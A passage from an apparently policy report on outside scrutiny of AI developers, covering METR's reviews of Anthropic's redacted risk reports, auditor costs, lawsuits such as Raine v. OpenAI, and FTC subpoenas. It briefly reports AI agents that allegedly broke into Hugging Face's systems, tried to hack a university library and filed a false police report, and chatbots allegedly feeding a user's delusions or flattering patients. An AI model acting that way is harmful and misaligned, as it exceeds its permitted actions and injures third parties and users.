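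METR's next two projects show how much the terms of a review can vary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked under an older agreement and saw only Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on far more information. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to tell readers about the removals, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

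Access to Anthropic's private August report gave METR details that the public version left out. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

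One of the tests in Anthropic's safety policy is whether the pace has doubled, so readers needed to know how close the company was to that point. They found out only because METR, an outsider, had read both versions. They still can't check METR's reasoning against the evidence Anthropic removed, so they have to rely on METR's reputation.

METR also relies on Anthropic for its access. Before the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing employees did much of the certification work on behalf of the American aviation regulator, and 39% of them reported undue pressure from management in internal surveys. METR's staff are in a better position because Anthropic can't fire them, but it could decline to invite them back, and no American law would require it to find a replacement.

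### Too few auditors, and what they would cost

Only a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI in January 2026, by the paper's estimate. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, Apollo Research had between 15 and 20, and Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. If an audit at the moderate level takes ten specialists six months, auditing ten developers twice a year would occupy 100 people full time. There are enough specialists in total, but most already have other work, and an expert on deceptive models can't do a biologist's share of an audit.

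Many of the best candidates own shares in the companies they would audit. The paper proposes barring lead auditors from holding such shares directly, but letting other experts help if they disclose theirs. It also proposes training academics and having large accounting or security firms lead teams of specialists. Desai similarly argues that technical testers understand models and assurance firms know how to examine management and records, but neither group is automatically qualified to do the other's job.

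Money could enlarge the field quickly. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that the company and Accenture, a large consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. Anthropic's share alone would average at least $200 million a year, about 200 times the paper's minimum estimate for an audit at the moderate level. But Accenture also makes money helping businesses adopt AI, which may make it reluctant to find serious faults in a popular model. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

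The paper's cost estimates are very uncertain. A limited audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, a moderate one $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. For the hypothetical start-up, which has $30 million in revenue and spends $200 million on research, a limited audit would cost 1% to 2% of revenue, but at most 0.3% of research spending. An audit at $5 million a year would cost 17% of revenue. The start-up can therefore afford a limited audit, and regulators should have a specific reason, such as a worrying result in a biology test, before they demand much more.

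Desai warns that smaller firms will go without assurance if it costs too much. That danger is greater for companies that build on other people's models. A limited audit could cost the 15-person start-up behind the health chatbot more than several employees' salaries, and it would mostly repeat work on a model that the start-up can't change. The start-up would gain more from reading a summary of the developer's audit, if the summary covered medical advice and the version of the model that the chatbot used.

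## Lawsuits by users and the Federal Trade Commission's inquiries

An outside auditor sees only what a developer agrees to show, but a judge can order the developer to disclose more. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, can also demand documents.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August, in the first case of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The family's lawyers list seven claims in Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. The parents want damages and a court order requiring safeguards for minors.

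Their main allegation is that OpenAI rushed the safety testing of GPT-4o, the model Adam used. They say that Altman learned in spring 2024 that Google would present a new model on 14 May, and moved GPT-4o's launch forward to 13 May. OpenAI then allegedly compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week, with Altman overruling staff who wanted more time. The complaint quotes an employee who said that colleagues "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". The one-week figure comes from press reports, so the family still has to prove it. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) repeats the allegation in a later case but adds no evidence for it.

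The parents also object to changes in OpenAI's instructions to the model. Until May 2024, they say, ChatGPT was supposed to refuse requests for self-harm content. Five days before the launch, OpenAI told it to offer support and crisis resources and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, the company allegedly took self-harm off its list of prohibited content and told the model to take extra care instead. The parents see this as an attempt to keep people talking. OpenAI may have had a better reason, since a flat refusal can leave a distressed person alone. Its internal messages from the time could show why it made the changes.

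OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It blames his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", according to TechSpot, and says he broke terms of service that forbid asking for advice about self-harm. According to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), the company also says ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI adds that the family quoted selectively from his chats.

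The argument about the terms of service seems weak, because a company can foresee that teenagers will break such a rule. The 100 referrals are better evidence for OpenAI, but they could also help the family by suggesting that the company's software repeatedly detected a crisis.

In February 2026 a San Francisco judge joined the case with 11 others against OpenAI and paused them all until a trial judge took over. OpenAI supported joining the cases and the Raines opposed it, according to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026). Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe 13 more suits filed in two days in October, eight by state attorneys general who accuse OpenAI of making false claims about safety. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026), the families are still learning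 whether the law can hold the company responsible.

### How a court would judge the testing

In a negligence claim, the court asks whether OpenAI took as much care as a reasonable company would have. Under strict product liability, a company can be liable for a defective design no matter how careful it was.

California has two tests for a defective design. Under the first, the family must show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and OpenAI's test results matter little. The second compares the design's dangers with its benefits. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering*, a 1978 California Supreme Court decision, once the family shows that the design contributed to the death, OpenAI must prove that the benefits were greater. A developer that cut its testing short would have less evidence of this.

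| What the court asks | What the family argues | Records that could help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Was the harm foreseeable? | Distressed teenagers were likely to confide in a chatbot that imitates empathy | OpenAI's list of risks before launch, warnings from staff and complaints from users |
| Was a safer design feasible? | ChatGPT already refused to reproduce copyrighted text, so it could have refused here too | Tests of stricter safeguards, including how often they blocked harmless conversations |
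| Was the warning adequate? | Nobody told parents that the safeguards could weaken in long conversations | The date when OpenAI's staff first learned of this |
| Did the fault cause the death? | The design and the missing warnings were a substantial factor | Adam's full transcripts and the alerts they set off |

The third row has the clearest link to risk assessment. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its system card included new results for GPT-4o. The complaint says that the older model had scored 100% on self-harm instructions when testers asked one question at a time, but 73.5% in conversations with several exchanges. The questions may have differed in other ways, and the results don't establish a 26.5% failure rate in everyday use. But people mostly use chatbots by having conversations, and on the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable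 in long conversations.

If OpenAI knew about the fault before the launch, the family could argue that the company should have fixed it or warned people. If OpenAI never ran the longer test, it couldn't simply plead ignorance, because a jury would ask whether a careful company would have run it.

Causation is probably the hardest thing for the family to prove. To win on the shortened testing alone, they would have to show that a longer evaluation would have found the fault, that a careful company would then have fixed it, and that the fix would probably have saved Adam. Their claim about the alerts is more direct. They say OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and never ended a conversation or notified his parents. California juries can divide responsibility by percentage, so a finding that Adam misused ChatGPT might reduce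 the damages OpenAI owes without clearing it of liability.

Foreseeability is harder to prove when the victim never used the chatbot. A woman is suing OpenAI over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, which she says ChatGPT encouraged. The company replied that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The strength of that defense depends on what the gunman wrote and whether anyone at OpenAI saw it.

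### What a system card leaves out

Before an American trial, each side can demand documents from the other and question its employees under oath. The Raines' lawyers could ask for the original test schedule for GPT-4o, the results of abandoned tests, and the messages in which staff asked for more time. A system card rarely contains any of these, because the company chooses what to publish. The documents could also show that the claim that GPT-4o's safety testing was squeezed into one week is wrong.

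Judges can order disclosure quickly. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, claiming that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence against her. A San Francisco judge gave the company until 17 April, eight days after she sued, to hand his chat logs to her lawyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The February order that joined the Raines' case with the others, however, barred new motions about disclosure during the pause.

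The public may never see what the lawyers learn. Judges often let companies keep commercial documents confidential, and a settlement can end the case before the documents are presented in court. The threat of disclosure may also discourage staff from writing down their worries. The law partly corrects for this, because a company can be liable for dangers it should have discovered, and a developer with no records will struggle to prove that its design was worth the risk.

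### Whether a chatbot is a product

Strict product liability generally does not cover services or ideas. The most important ruling so far on whether a chatbot is a product came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a mother filed after the death of her 14-year-old son, who had used the Character.AI companion app. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as missing age checks, but not for claims about ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment.

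Google was also a defendant, because Character.AI's founders had developed the underlying technology while working there. Conway let the mother argue that Google was liable as the maker of a component and for helping Character.AI to cause harm. In January 2026 both companies agreed to settle with the mother and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no appeals court will review the ruling. The ruling came early in the case, when the judge had to assume that the mother's allegations were true, and it doesn't bind the California court hearing *Raine*.

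It also offers only limited help with an ordinary downstream app. Under the usual American rule, the maker of a component is liable if the component itself is defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into a product and that integration made the product defective. The developer behind the clinic's health chatbot might therefore be liable for a model that flatters patients into stopping their tablets, but probably not for the clinic's closed phone line. Google's ties to Character.AI were unusually close, so a developer that only sells access through an API would have a better defence.

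Other rulings have left these issues open. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a case over a murder-suicide in which ChatGPT had allegedly fed the killer's delusions, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge rejected an argument that a similar state case should block the federal one, but did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

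### The FTC's orders and subpoenas

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC demand information from companies for a study, even if no victim has sued and it doesn't suspect anyone of breaking the law. In September 2025 it used this power to order Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. It asked how the companies test for harm before and after release, enforce age limits and make money from users' attention.

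The subpoenas the FTC sent to Anthropic and OpenAI on 14 October 2026 are more serious, because they gather evidence for a possible lawsuit. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that each runs to more than 50 pages and asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), an FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas, which are part of a probe that began in the summer.

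OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). Later in October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models, according to the Axios story *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

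The FTC can act against unfair and deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. The break-in at Hugging Face fits neither definition well, because the agents attacked another company's systems rather than OpenAI's customers. The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC may compare the companies' safety claims with their practices, as California's attorney general is doing in his suit against OpenAI.

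The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of this general ban. It can obtain an order that requires specific precautions, often for 20 years, and seek fines if the company breaks it.

### What victims can recover, and when

Lawsuits are the main mechanism considered so far that compensates the people harmed, since fines go to governments. Liability also has no threshold, so a company with ten employees and a dangerous model can be sued as easily as Google, although it may be unable to pay damages.

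Litigation is slow, however. OpenAI tested GPT-4o in spring 2024, so a verdict in *Raine* in 2027 would concern testing done three years earlier, on a model the company has since replaced several times. The prospect of paying damages can still make a developer more careful today, but only if its managers expect victims to find out what happened, sue and win. If one victim in ten does so, and each recovers the full value of the harm, the developer pays for a tenth of the total harm.

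Small losses spread over many people are the least likely to reach a court. If bad tax advice from a chatbot cost 10 million users $30 each, the total would be $300 million, but nobody would hire a lawyer to recover $30. A class action can combine such claims, and Bernard and Hendrix describe a proposed one over OpenAI's collection of children's data. Class actions work badly when each person's injury needs separate proof, as injuries from bad medical advice or emotional dependence would.

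In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits ask a California court for an order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their examples include agents that allegedly tried to hack a university's digital library and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The nonprofits don't have to prove how much each victim lost, but as private plaintiffs they must show that they lost money or property themselves. That requirement, which doesn't apply to the attorney general, could end the case early.

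### Disasters larger than the company

A company can't pay more than it is worth. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. Its shareholders can lose at most $1 trillion, so they have a financial reason to care about only $100 million of that, and other people bear the rest.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes a way to close this gap in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a model causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the disaster the developer had risked. If the developer in the example expected three such accidents a year, an extra $300 million for each would cover the missing $900 million. The developer would have a reason to reduce the risk before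 any disaster happened. Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, which would give insurers a reason to examine their precautions.

The extra damages depend on a probability nobody knows. If the chance of disaster were one in 100,000, the right addition would be $30 million per accident, but if it were one in 1,000, the addition would be $3 billion. Expert witnesses could defend any of these figures, and a jury would have little basis for choosing between them. The US Supreme Court has also said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional. For an accident that did $5 million in damage, an extra $300 million would be 60 times the compensation.
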